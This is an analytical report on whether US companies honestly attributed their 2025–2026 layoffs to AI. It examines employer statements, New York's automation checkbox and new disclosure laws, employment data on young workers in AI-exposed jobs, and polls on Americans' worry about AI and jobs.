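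Blaming AI for layoffs therefore did not reliably raise a company's share price, which weakens the argument that AI was an excuse. But executives act on what they expect, and Block's 16% gain was far more conspicuous than the small losses at other companies. AI could also be a better excuse than weak sales even if it raised no company's share price. Testing this would require comparing companies that blamed AI with similar companies that cut as many jobs and blamed weak sales. If the second group's shares fell further, an average change of zero would be a good result for the companies that blamed AI.

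By late 2025, Goldman Sachs had found that investors were punishing companies for layoffs attributed to AI, according to a column quoted in the forum post *A survey of 1,000 hiring managers*. Companies still attributed record numbers of cuts to AI in spring 2026. Some may have hoped to repeat Block's success, but they may also have cited AI because they believed it was the reason.

By late summer many companies had become more careful about linking layoffs to AI. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) reports that the online marketplace Etsy said its 220 job cuts "weren't driven by AI", and that Microsoft said AI was not replacing the 4,800 roles it had eliminated in July. Patreon, which lets fans pay artists and writers, similarly denied that AI was behind its decision to cut 20% of its staff. All three added that AI was changing how they worked or the skills they needed.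 An Etsy spokesperson told Axios that the company had chosen its wording deliberately. Andy Challenger warned that a reputation for replacing employees with software could "taint a company".

Challenger's count of AI-attributed cuts also fell steeply over the summer, though AI tools had not become worse. If companies stopped citing AI because the public disliked hearing it, the fall is weak evidence of how much work software was doing. The rise in the spring would be weak evidence too, because citing AI was still fashionable then.

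### What managers say about their own explanations

The careers site Resume.org surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers. According to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints do.

The rest of the survey, which Conffab's *The Great Turnover* (2026) reposted, doesn't support the common reading of that figure, that 59% of managers admitted to lying. Only 9% of the managers said AI had fully replaced any roles, but another 45% said it had partly reduced their need for new hires, and 45% reported little or no effect.

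If the same managers answered both questions, at least 50% emphasized AI without having fully replaced any role with it. But 54% had seen some effect on staffing, so as few as 5% may have emphasized AI when it had made almost no difference. The survey is therefore good evidence that managers exaggerated AI's role, but much weaker evidence that they invented it. It also covered hiring managers, who are not the people who write a large company's layoff memo.

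Tom's Hardware reports that in a December 2025 *Harvard Business Review* survey of just over 1,000 executives worldwide, more than 600 said they had laid people off in anticipation of what AI would be able to do. Only 2% said they had made large layoffs because of AI they were already using.

This suggests that many AI-attributed cuts were bets on what AI would soon be able to do. If an executive cuts 500 jobs because she expects next year's software to do the work, AI really is the cause of the layoffs. But it is misleading to write in a memo that the software can already do the work, and the remaining employees have to do it in the meantime.

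*A CCO’s Guide to Layoff Messaging in the Age of AI* (2026), by the research firm Gartner, estimates that less than 1% of layoffs in 2025 were directly tied to productivity gains from AI. Employers attributed about 4.5% of that year's announced cuts to AI. If the two percentages are comparable, productivity gains account for less than a quarter of the AI-attributed cuts. The rest were not necessarily AI washing, because they include cuts made to pay for AI, which Gartner says are increasingly common.

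An Atlanta Federal Reserve study cited by Ma found that about 90% of executives thought AI had not yet made their companies more productive. That makes widespread replacement of workers unlikely. It is weaker evidence about Block or Salesforce, since companies that build AI tools could easily be among the other 10%.

### New York's checkbox and the laws that followed

Hardly anyone checks the reasons companies give for layoffs. New York does require employers to report layoffs to the state on a form with a checkbox for automation, but none of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices by May 2026 had ticked it.

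None of the 160 companies that filed notices in New York ticked the automation box, which would be very unlikely if many employers had been willing to do so. If 5% had been willing, the chance of finding no ticks would be about 1 in 3,700 (0.95^160). If only 1% had been willing, it would be about 1 in 5. The share of employers prepared to name automation on the form was therefore probably below 2%. Challenger's much higher percentages are consistent with this because they are shares of jobs and depend heavily on a few large technology companies. But any company that told investors AI was doing the work, and also filed a notice in New York during that time, left the box blank.

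Employers may have innocent reasons to leave the box blank. The National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) notes that the state never amended the underlying law, so employers may doubt that they have to answer, although Gutstein and Uddin (2025), two lawyers who explained the form to employers, call the box mandatory. Employers may also be unsure what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only reason. A company that cut jobs in the hope of better software next year could honestly leave the box blank. The notices also cover only large events, such as a layoff of 250 or more full-time employees within 30 days.

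The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Several legislatures have tried to improve on the checkbox.

| Where | What employers must or would have to report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Whether layoffs are connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
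| California | When AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
| New York | Yearly reports on how AI affects hiring and business practices, from businesses with more than 50 employees | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 |
| US Congress | AI-related layoffs, reported to the Department of Labor by companies and federal agencies | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026 |

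Giella describes the Connecticut and federal measures, and Post Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes the New York bill. In late August, the bill's sponsors were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). California will also publish a quarterly summary of these job losses, but its law leaves the existing penalties for faulty layoff notices unchanged, according to the law firm Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

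All four measures rely on employers to judge their own motives. Another New York proposal, described in The National Law Review, would make employers list the tasks they plan to automate and name the AI system's supplier. Outsiders could check a list of tasks much more easily than a general reason. However, the same bill would entitle affected workers to 90 days of continued work, equivalent wages or retraining. An employer that admitted to using AI would then owe its staff more than one that blamed a weak market, so the bill could give employers a reason to deny AI's role rather than exaggerate it.

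A University of Maryland (2026) study of postings on company career pages found that sectors where AI hiring grew fastest often had stronger demand for workers overall. The researchers suggested overhiring and cost-cutting as other explanations for the recent layoffs. A brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) cites a finding that companies that adopted AI employed 10% more people two years later, though this may be because growing companies are quicker to buy new software. These findings are averages, so they can't show whether a particular company gave its true reason for a layoff.

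### Replies to the critics

Executives accused of AI washing have mostly answered as Dorsey did, conceding some overhiring but denying that it explains the whole cut. Block and Cloudflare can also cite their rapid growth at the time.

Andy Challenger, whose firm has collected more of these announcements than anyone, takes employers' explanations fairly seriously. When he published the record figures for May, he said that AI "isn't yet the jobpocalypse some predicted" but that companies were already acting on it, and that the open question was how fast it would change the workforce. Companies can act on AI without replacing people with it, however. He also saw a move toward an AI-driven economy behind some of the cuts that employers had attributed to mergers and bankruptcies. His firm sells services to companies that are laying people off, so he has little reason to accuse them of making excuses.

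The claim that AI replaced workers is more believable for some jobs than for others. Stephany, one of the economists the *Guardian* interviewed about AI washing, found Salesforce's account of its support cuts plausible because current AI systems can do much of what support staff do. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told the *Financial Times* that boards were increasingly ordering managers to automate customer service.

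Employers may also say too little about AI. *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey in which most of the laid-off workers had never heard from their employer that AI was involved. A former Oracle strategist, whom the *Financial Times* calls Lindsay, said the company had pressed employees to use AI and that they were training something that would "ultimately replace us". Workers can, however, be wrong about why they lost their jobs.

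Oxford Economics argued that if AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should be growing faster, and it saw no such acceleration. This argument doesn't depend on employers being honest about why they cut jobs. It is a good reply to predictions of mass unemployment, but it can't show whether a particular company used AI as an excuse, because the layoffs attributed to AI are too few to noticeably change national productivity. Even if software had taken over all 54,836 jobs that employers attributed to AI in 2025, output per worker in a labor force of 170 million would have risen by only about 0.03%.

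A motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. If executives would have cited AI whether or not it caused the layoffs, their statements are not evidence either way, and the company's other disclosures have to be examined. *Human Resources Director*, drawing on advice from Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor data firm Lightcast, suggests that an AI plan looks much like ordinary cost-cutting if it doesn't specify the work it changes. Salesforce, which specified customer support, passes this test more easily than Cloudflare, which reported only how much more its staff used AI. Block passes it for programming but not for its other departments.

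## What employment data show about AI and job losses

Researchers can use employment data to look for AI's effects without relying on what employers say. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, employment in AI-exposed occupations (those with many tasks that AI could do or speed up) should have fallen relative to other occupations. It did for workers in their early twenties, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable loss, and the national totals show no surge in layoffs.

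### The job market during the poll and afterwards

In early June, while Ipsos was polling, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 172,000 jobs in May. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the jobs site Indeed, said this was about three times what forecasters had expected, according to KATC's *US job market extends winning streak with 172,000 new positions* (2026). The biggest gains were in leisure and hospitality, local government and health care. Unemployment was 4.3%.

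The Bureau of Labor Statistics revises each month's figure as more employers report, and in July it lowered its initially strong estimate of May's job gain to 129,000, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026). By December the figure was 63,000, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which collects the Bureau's data. People who thought in June that the job market was worse than the headlines suggested were therefore right.

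Employers added an average of about 58,000 jobs a month from June to November. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that they cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the loss to high interest rates and inflation.

Unemployment fell to 4.0%. New claims for unemployment benefits had dropped in July to their lowest weekly level since 1969, according to The Irish Times, and were again at their lowest in decades at the start of December.

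Unemployment can fall while hiring is weak if fewer people are looking for work. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs attributed the slowdown in job growth in late 2025 to tariff uncertainty and a sharp drop in immigration, according to the bank's *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026). With fewer immigrants arriving, the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Payroll Employment Unexpectedly Declined in July* (2026) attributed that month's lower unemployment mostly to a shrinking labor force. The share of adults working or looking for work fell from 62.5% in November 2025 to 61.8% a year later. Some of those who left the labor force will have retired, but others may have given up looking, and the unemployment rate leaves out both groups.

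### Industries and occupations that AI could affect most

AI adoption has been fastest in finance and in information, the sector that includes technology and media companies. Together these sectors lost an average of 28,000 jobs a month in the first part of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tech, finance sectors in US losing 28,000 jobs monthly* (2026), which attributed the losses to AI.

Job losses in the information sector began too early for AI to have started them. Human Resources Director's *The information sector has been shrinking for 3 years* dates the decline to February 2023 and counts 227,000 jobs lost since January 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and few employers could have replaced anyone with it within three months. Interest rates were rising at the time, and technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring. AI might still explain why the losses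 sped up in 2026.

Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab found that layoffs in the information sector had been rising since December 2025, but they could not link the rise directly to AI, The Irish Times reported. The timing fits both the wave of AI-attributed cuts and the fall in software companies' share prices.

Average hourly earnings in the sector rose 5.2% in the year to August, compared with 3.1% across all private employers, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech's jobs recession isn't over, and August's data proves it* (2026). This suggests that companies still need these workers, but average pay also rises when a company stops hiring juniors, because the average then includes fewer low salaries.

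The Budget Lab's 2025 report, which its researchers summarized in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, measured how the mix of occupations had changed in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people should have been working in the jobs at greatest risk, but the researchers found a broadly stable labor market. In February, *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn’t showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the Budget Lab had still found no sign of major disruption. The later analysis described in The Irish Times found little difference between AI-exposed work and other work in wages, job growth or hiring.

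The Yale researchers found so little change in the national mix of occupations that they hardly need to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates or overhiring. Their method is more likely to miss an effect than to show one that doesn't exist. Strong demand for an occupation's services could hide jobs lost to AI, and a problem that affects only people starting their careers barely changes the national mix.

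Federal data do show a decline in a narrower group of occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs, as exposed to AI. Employment in them fell 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). If these occupations had grown at the national rate, they would have had about 100,000 more jobs. Customer service representatives had some of the heaviest losses, which fits Salesforce's claim that AI had reduced its need for support staff.

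JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data* reports a steeper fall of 1.6% when medical secretaries are left out. But leaving out a fast-growing occupation makes any group look worse, and the growth in medical secretaries shows that demand, in this case for health care, can outweigh automation. The figures also don't account for other causes. Secretarial work was declining long before generative AI, and the data end several months before the wave of layoffs began.

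Employers might also respond to AI by paying people less. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI. Comparing changes in more and less exposed occupations removes the effect of anything that hit both equally, but not of a shock that hit one group harder. The decline was largest for service workers and the lowest-paid quarter, whose wages had grown unusually fast during the pandemic labor shortage, so it may have had little to do with AI.

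### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best evidence that AI has affected jobs comes from the payroll records of young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 million to 5 million employees at a time. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using an earlier rating of which tasks a language model could help with.

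Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young people in the exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, compared with 110 if those jobs had grown at the same rate as the others. The researchers therefore put the shortfall at 19%, up from 15% in July 2025.

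Employers were hiring fewer young people to replace those who left, rather than laying off 19% of their young staff. The rate at which young workers left their employers fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention one study, by Hyman and others, that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among AI-exposed college-educated workers in California.

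#### Could something else explain the gap?

Higher interest rates are one alternative explanation, because they make companies cut back on expansion, which affects some kinds of work more than others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusting for each factor. The table gives the results for 22- to 25-year-olds at firms with records going back to 2018.

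| Adjustment | How far employment growth in the most exposed jobs fell behind |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | 17.3 |
| How much people actually work from home | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, working from home and college degrees together | 8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changed the gap, but accounting for education halved it. In the last two rows, the 95% margin of error includes zero, so the remaining gap could be due to chance.

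The education result has two possible explanations, and the data can't be used to determine which is right. Something unrelated to AI may have made it harder for young graduates to find work, and graduates happen to work in occupations exposed to AI. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, since so much of that knowledge is written down. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

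Overhiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the gap. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, so the end of the technology boom doesn't fully explain it. But companies in other industries can overhire too. A company that freezes hiring hurts young applicants for every kind of job, so a better test compares jobs that are more and less exposed to AI within the same company. In their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers wrote that these estimates still point in the same direction but had become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis.

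Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%, although weak demand for what these occupations produce should have hurt experienced workers too. This doesn't rule out weak demand, because a company facing it may keep its experienced staff and stop recruiting. But the gap between younger and older workers also depends on how people use AI. The researchers used records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly helps a person do it. Youth employment fell only in the first group, a pattern that neither interest rates nor weak demand would obviously cause.

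Jobs exposed to AI, many of them in offices, held up better than others during the pandemic in 2020, so some of their later decline could have been a return to normal. The researchers reply that these jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then fell below it.

The gap may not be the same size nationwide. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed jobs and includes only companies that survived the whole period. National surveys show a smaller gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused all of the gap or any particular share of it.

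#### Other evidence on young people

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found a similar pattern among new graduates. Those from the most AI-exposed college majors had employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower at the start of their careers. Part of the loss in earnings came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors, which helps explain why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay. A company may pay its junior programmers as much as before, while a computer science graduate it turns away earns less elsewhere.

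Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) also reports weaker hiring demand in highly exposed occupations, particularly for junior positions. SIEPR cites studies that found negative effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing only partly supports AI as the explanation, since ChatGPT came out at the end of that year.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) is more skeptical. It reports that unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs. This is good evidence that something other than AI weakened the job market for young people in general. But it doesn't explain why exposed jobs did worse than others, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among jobs that don't require a degree.

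### Estimates of the total effect

Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost*, published in April 2026, estimated that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point. The bank's economists combined measures of how easily AI could replace workers in each occupation and how much it could help them. They attributed a loss of about 25,000 jobs a month to AI replacing workers and a gain of about 9,000 to occupations where it makes workers more useful, according to Lichtenberg's *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month* (2026).

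Goldman's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month comes to 192,000 a year, which is only about 0.1% of the labor force but large compared with recent job growth. After the August revisions, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) put average growth over the past year at 34,000 jobs a month. If Goldman's estimate is right, growth without AI would have been nearly 50% higher.

Goldman's Elsie Peng, who wrote the research, thought the true effect was probably smaller, because the estimate doesn't fully count jobs building data centers or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. The estimate could also be too high if overhiring or high interest rates led to job losses in the occupations that AI could most easily take over, because a method that compares occupations by their exposure to AI can attribute those losses to AI. In July, the Miami Herald reported that Briggs put the loss at 10,000 to 15,000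 jobs a month.

Employers attributed an average of about 17,500 job cuts a month to AI from January to May, which is close to Goldman's figure of 16,000. But Goldman's figure is a net effect that includes people companies never hired, so neither figure is evidence for the other.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years.

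A 0.7% cut over three years, applied to the roughly 163 million Americans with jobs, would eliminate about 1.1 million jobs. That is more than 30,000 a month, about twice the monthly loss Goldman estimated AI had been causing. Most firms would not contribute to that loss. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, about 60% of firms expected no effect on employment, some 15% expected a reduction of less than 5%, and around 5% expected a larger one.

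The survey asks executives about AI alone, so its accuracy depends on their ability to separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates. They have less reason to impress anyone in an economists' survey than in a letter to shareholders. But their forecasts cover only existing companies, and will miss the effect on jobs if AI helps new firms start or drives some existing ones out of business. Yotzov and colleagues found that employees were more optimistic than executives, and expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

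### What AI could do at the time

These estimates also predate the technology they are now used to judge, since the executives answered between November 2025 and January 2026. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Patwardhan and others had recently found that AI systems matched or beat industry professionals on a set of economically valuable tasks nearly half the time. That was enough to shrink some jobs, but a company that gave AI all such work would have got worse results about half the time. Even at Block, an AI tool was making only 15% of software changes almost unaided in April.

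The leading AI systems improved considerably between then and November. Companies need time to reorganize around new tools, and the ADP data stop in June, so a small effect up to that point is weak evidence about the effect of the systems available at the end of the year. But it does count against the idea that AI had already replaced workers on a large scale when Ipsos ran its poll.

### Why big layoffs barely change the totals

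Amazon's two rounds of cuts, Oracle's reduction over the year to May, and the layoffs at Meta and Block total about 63,000 jobs. That is less than 4% of the 1.7 million layoffs and discharges in a typical month in the United States. Their share of any one month's total was even smaller, because the cuts were spread over many months and some were abroad.

Companies that make headlines are also unusual. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that executives at larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces, while those at smaller firms expected modest gains. They also found little evidence of a near-term fall in total employment. A hospital that hires ten nurses gets no national coverage. Such hiring can offset a software company's layoffs in total employment, but it does much less for the software engineers, who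 can't easily become nurses.

A company can also shrink without a layoff. If 100 of its 1,000 employees resign or retire in a year and it replaces only 50 of them, its workforce shrinks by 5%. The people it would have hired don't appear in any count of layoffs. Many of them can't claim unemployment benefits, because eligibility generally depends on previous work. They count as unemployed while they look for a job, but not if they stop looking and go back to college.

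Overall employment can remain stable despite a 19% shortfall among young workers because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. If those jobs had grown as fast as the others, total employment in the sample would have been at most about 1.2% higher after three and a half years. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample over that time, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

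## How worry about AI and jobs changed before and after the cuts

Americans were more pessimistic about AI and jobs in 2026 than they had been a year or two earlier. Quinnipiac University, Gallup and the Pew Research Center each repeated earlier questions, and the share of pessimistic answers rose by 3 to 14 percentage points. But none of them polled just before Amazon announced its first round of cuts in October 2025, so part of the rise may have come earlier. Before the cuts began, most Americans already expected AI to lead to job losses.

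### Why the 53% has no trend of its own

Ipsos appears to have written the household question for the June 2026 poll. Ipsos gives each question a code ending in a year, and this one ends in 26. Its number falls between those of questions about SpaceX's planned share sale and a martial arts event at the White House on June 14, both in the news that month. Reuters compared another question from the poll with an earlier result but gave no earlier figure for this one. The 53% therefore has no direct trend to show whether household worry had changed.

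Later in June, 52% of the 1,262 adults surveyed by Ipsos (2026) said that employment and jobs in general were on the wrong track. That share is close to the 53% who feared that AI would put someone in their household out of work, but the two questions measure different things. Democrats and Republicans were much further apart on the general question, where 77% and 23% chose "wrong track", than on the AI question, where 61% and 47% feared a job loss in their household.

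Reuters reported that the "increased use" of AI concerned 68% of adults in 2023 and 73% in June 2026. The 68% probably comes from a May 2023 poll, in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about AI's negative effects, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

The two polls seem to have used different methods. The Hill (2023) reports a "credibility interval" of 2 points for the May 2023 poll, a term Ipsos used for polls of people who had volunteered for online panels. In 2026 Ipsos used its randomly recruited panel. Both polls had more than 4,400 respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 points. But the volunteers' enthusiasm for new products may have lowered the 2023 figure, so the true rise could be smaller than 5 points. Most of the three years between the polls came before the wave of cuts, and the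 question doesn't mention jobs.

An Ipsos poll from August 2025 gives a better measure of worry before most of the cuts. It found that 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would be "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to a Reuters report carried by the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld. Ipsos interviewed 4,446 adults from August 13 to 18, according to its *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), and used the same panel in June 2026. The August interviews ended ten weeks before Amazon's October announcement.

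In June 2026, 75% of respondents were concerned that AI would eliminate jobs in some professions. In an earlier Ipsos poll, 71% were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work for good. The 4-point difference doesn't measure a rise in concern, because Ipsos changed the question. The June question is also easier to agree with, since a person can expect AI to eliminate telemarketing jobs without expecting too many people to be permanently out of work. Concern about other people's jobs was therefore probably close to its June 2026 level before most of the companies announced their cuts.

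### Questions that pollsters repeated

Quinnipiac University (2026) published polls on AI in April 2025 and March 2026. In both, it asked adults whether AI was likely to increase or decrease "the number of job opportunities for people", and asked those with jobs how concerned they were that AI might make their job obsolete.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a survey, conducted with Bentley University, about what AI will do to the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and asked about the next 20 years. It had last asked that question in August 2024.

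In two other surveys, Gallup asks workers about their own jobs, with one covering whether they worry that technology could make their job obsolete and the other how likely it is that technology will eliminate their job within five years. LatestLY (2026) reported the second survey's results from February 2026.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults how worried they were about losing their job or having their hours reduced because of AI. It asked the question only once and reports the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

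| Whose jobs | Poll | Answer | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's | Quinnipiac University | AI will decrease job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | +14 |
| The country's | Gallup | AI will reduce US jobs within 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) | +6 |
| The country's | Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs within 20 years | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) | +7 |
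| The household's | Ipsos | Concerned that AI will put someone out of work | none | 53% (June 2026) | unknown |
| One's own | Quinnipiac University, employed adults | Concerned that AI may make my job obsolete | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) | +9 |
| One's own | Gallup, in Saad, workers | Worried that technology could make my job obsolete | 20% (2025) | 27% (August 2026) | +7 |
| One's own | Gallup, in LatestLY, workers | Technology is likely to eliminate my job within five years | 15% (2025) | 18% (February 2026) | +3 |
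| One's own | Annenberg Public Policy Center, all adults | Worried about losing my job or hours because of AI | none | 29% (February–March 2026) | unknown |

If household worry rose by as many points as the answers to the repeated questions, it would have been between 39% and 50% in 2025. This is a rough guess, because nobody knows whether people's fears for their households change along with their other fears about AI and jobs. But it suggests that a large minority already feared for their households before the cuts.

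### What people expected for the country

Quinnipiac found the largest rise, and most of it came from a drop in more hopeful answers. The share expecting more job opportunities fell from 13% to 7%, and the share expecting little difference fell from 24% to 18%. The undecided share hardly changed.

In this poll, 70% of respondents predicted fewer opportunities for people in general, but less than a third of those with jobs were concerned about their own. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) therefore misdescribed the poll when it reported that "growing majorities" feared AI would take away "their jobs".

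Much of the pessimism that looks new in a one-year comparison was a return to earlier views. In Gallup's polling, the share expecting AI to reduce US jobs rose 6 points, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, but it had been 75% before the 2025 dip. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good also fell, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, before rising to 39%.

Pew's 7-point rise took place over 22 months. If it was steady, only about 2.5 points came after Amazon's announcement in October 2025. The rise may have been uneven, and Pew published no reading between its two polls that would show when opinions changed.

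All three pollsters asked what people expected, not what they feared. A retired teacher can predict that AI will reduce the number of jobs without worrying about it. The rise from 56% to 70% therefore doesn't mean that another 14% of Americans had become anxious.

Young adults' expectations changed more than most. McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that the share of Americans under 30 expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, compared with a rise from 58% to 63% among those 65 and older. Gallup found a similar rise among adults under 30, from 62% to 75% in one year. Quinnipiac University did not publish the same comparison over time, but in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) it described Generation Z as the group most pessimistic about jobs.

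The polls agree less about people later in their careers. Gallup found a 9-point rise, to 84%, among those aged 45 to 59, while Pew found a 3-point rise among those aged 50 to 64. The polls used different age groups and starting dates, which may explain part of the gap.

### Workers' fears for their own jobs

Fear for one's own job is less common than pessimism about the country, but it grew by a larger proportion. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share of workers concerned about their own jobs rose from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026, a relative increase of about 43%. The share who were not concerned at all fell from 56% to 48%.

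Quinnipiac's result is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 21% to 30% would be within the usual margin of error only if each poll had reached fewer than about 180 people with jobs, though weighting would raise that threshold somewhat. National polls normally reach several times that number.

Gallup's rise of 7 points is less certain. A poll of 1,000 adults might include 550 to 600 workers. With that many in each year, the margin of error for the change would be about 5 points before accounting for weighting, so the true rise could be quite small. But Quinnipiac found a similar rise with a different question, which makes it more likely that both are real.

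Workers' fears for their own jobs rose only in the year of the wave of cuts. In the two years before it, they were flat or falling slightly, although AI tools were improving and spreading. Quinnipiac found that 24% of workers were concerned in May 2023, slightly more than in April 2025. Gallup's figure was 22% in August 2023 and 20% two years later.

But Gallup had found an equally large jump before. Marketplace (2023) reported that the share of workers worried about technology rose by 7 points between 2021 and 2023, after staying fairly flat since 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT during those two years, but employers attributed only about 4,200 job cuts to AI in all of 2023. Workers' fears can evidently rise this much without a wave of AI-attributed layoffs.

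Before the earlier jump, workers without a college degree were much more concerned than graduates, but by 2023 the two groups were about equally concerned, according to Gallup. Office workers were therefore already uneasy about technology more than two years before Amazon and Block cut their jobs.

Gallup's question about how likely workers thought they were to lose their jobs in the next five years produced the smallest rise, from 15% to 18%. A worker can worry about losing a job without thinking it likely, so this is a stricter measure than a question about worry. The timing may also matter, since Gallup carried out the poll in February, before the record number of AI-attributed cuts that spring (Sanders, 2026).

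Makridis (2026), in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, analyzed four rounds of Gallup's worker surveys from 2023 to early 2026. People who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely to fear losing their jobs within five years as those who used it a few times a month or year. Employees with well-organized managers were an exception. Fear of job loss could therefore have grown as more people used AI at work, even if none of them had read about layoffs.

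Annenberg's 29% covers all adults, including the 30% who were not working, so it isn't directly comparable to Quinnipiac's 30%. Among those working, about 41% were worried (29 out of 70). Annenberg's question also covered reduced hours, which can affect people who expect to keep their jobs. Worry was most common among adults aged 30 to 49, at 44%, and was only 8% among those 65 and older, most of whom were not working.

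### The same people before and after the spring layoffs

Annenberg interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19. Because 1,241 people took part both times, little of the change it found comes from differences in who took part. Most polls interview different people each time, which accounts for some of the change they find. Between Annenberg's two rounds, Meta and Intuit announced their layoffs and the monthly count of AI-attributed cuts reached its record.

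The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years fell from 42% to 39%. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so the fall could be chance. A small rise in pessimism is possible, but a large one is very unlikely. The result is nearly the same among only those people who answered both times.

Over the same four months, opposition to building data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, and again the result was similar among people interviewed twice. This shows that the survey could detect a large change in opinion. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed local data centers, and that opposition was strongest among adults under 30, at 70%.

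These results suggest that the spring layoffs did not turn Americans against AI in general, but they don't show whether fears about jobs grew. The question about the United States covers everything AI might do, and in the first round 57% of adults expected AI to help medical research. Someone could have become more worried about layoffs and more hopeful about medical research without changing their overall answer.

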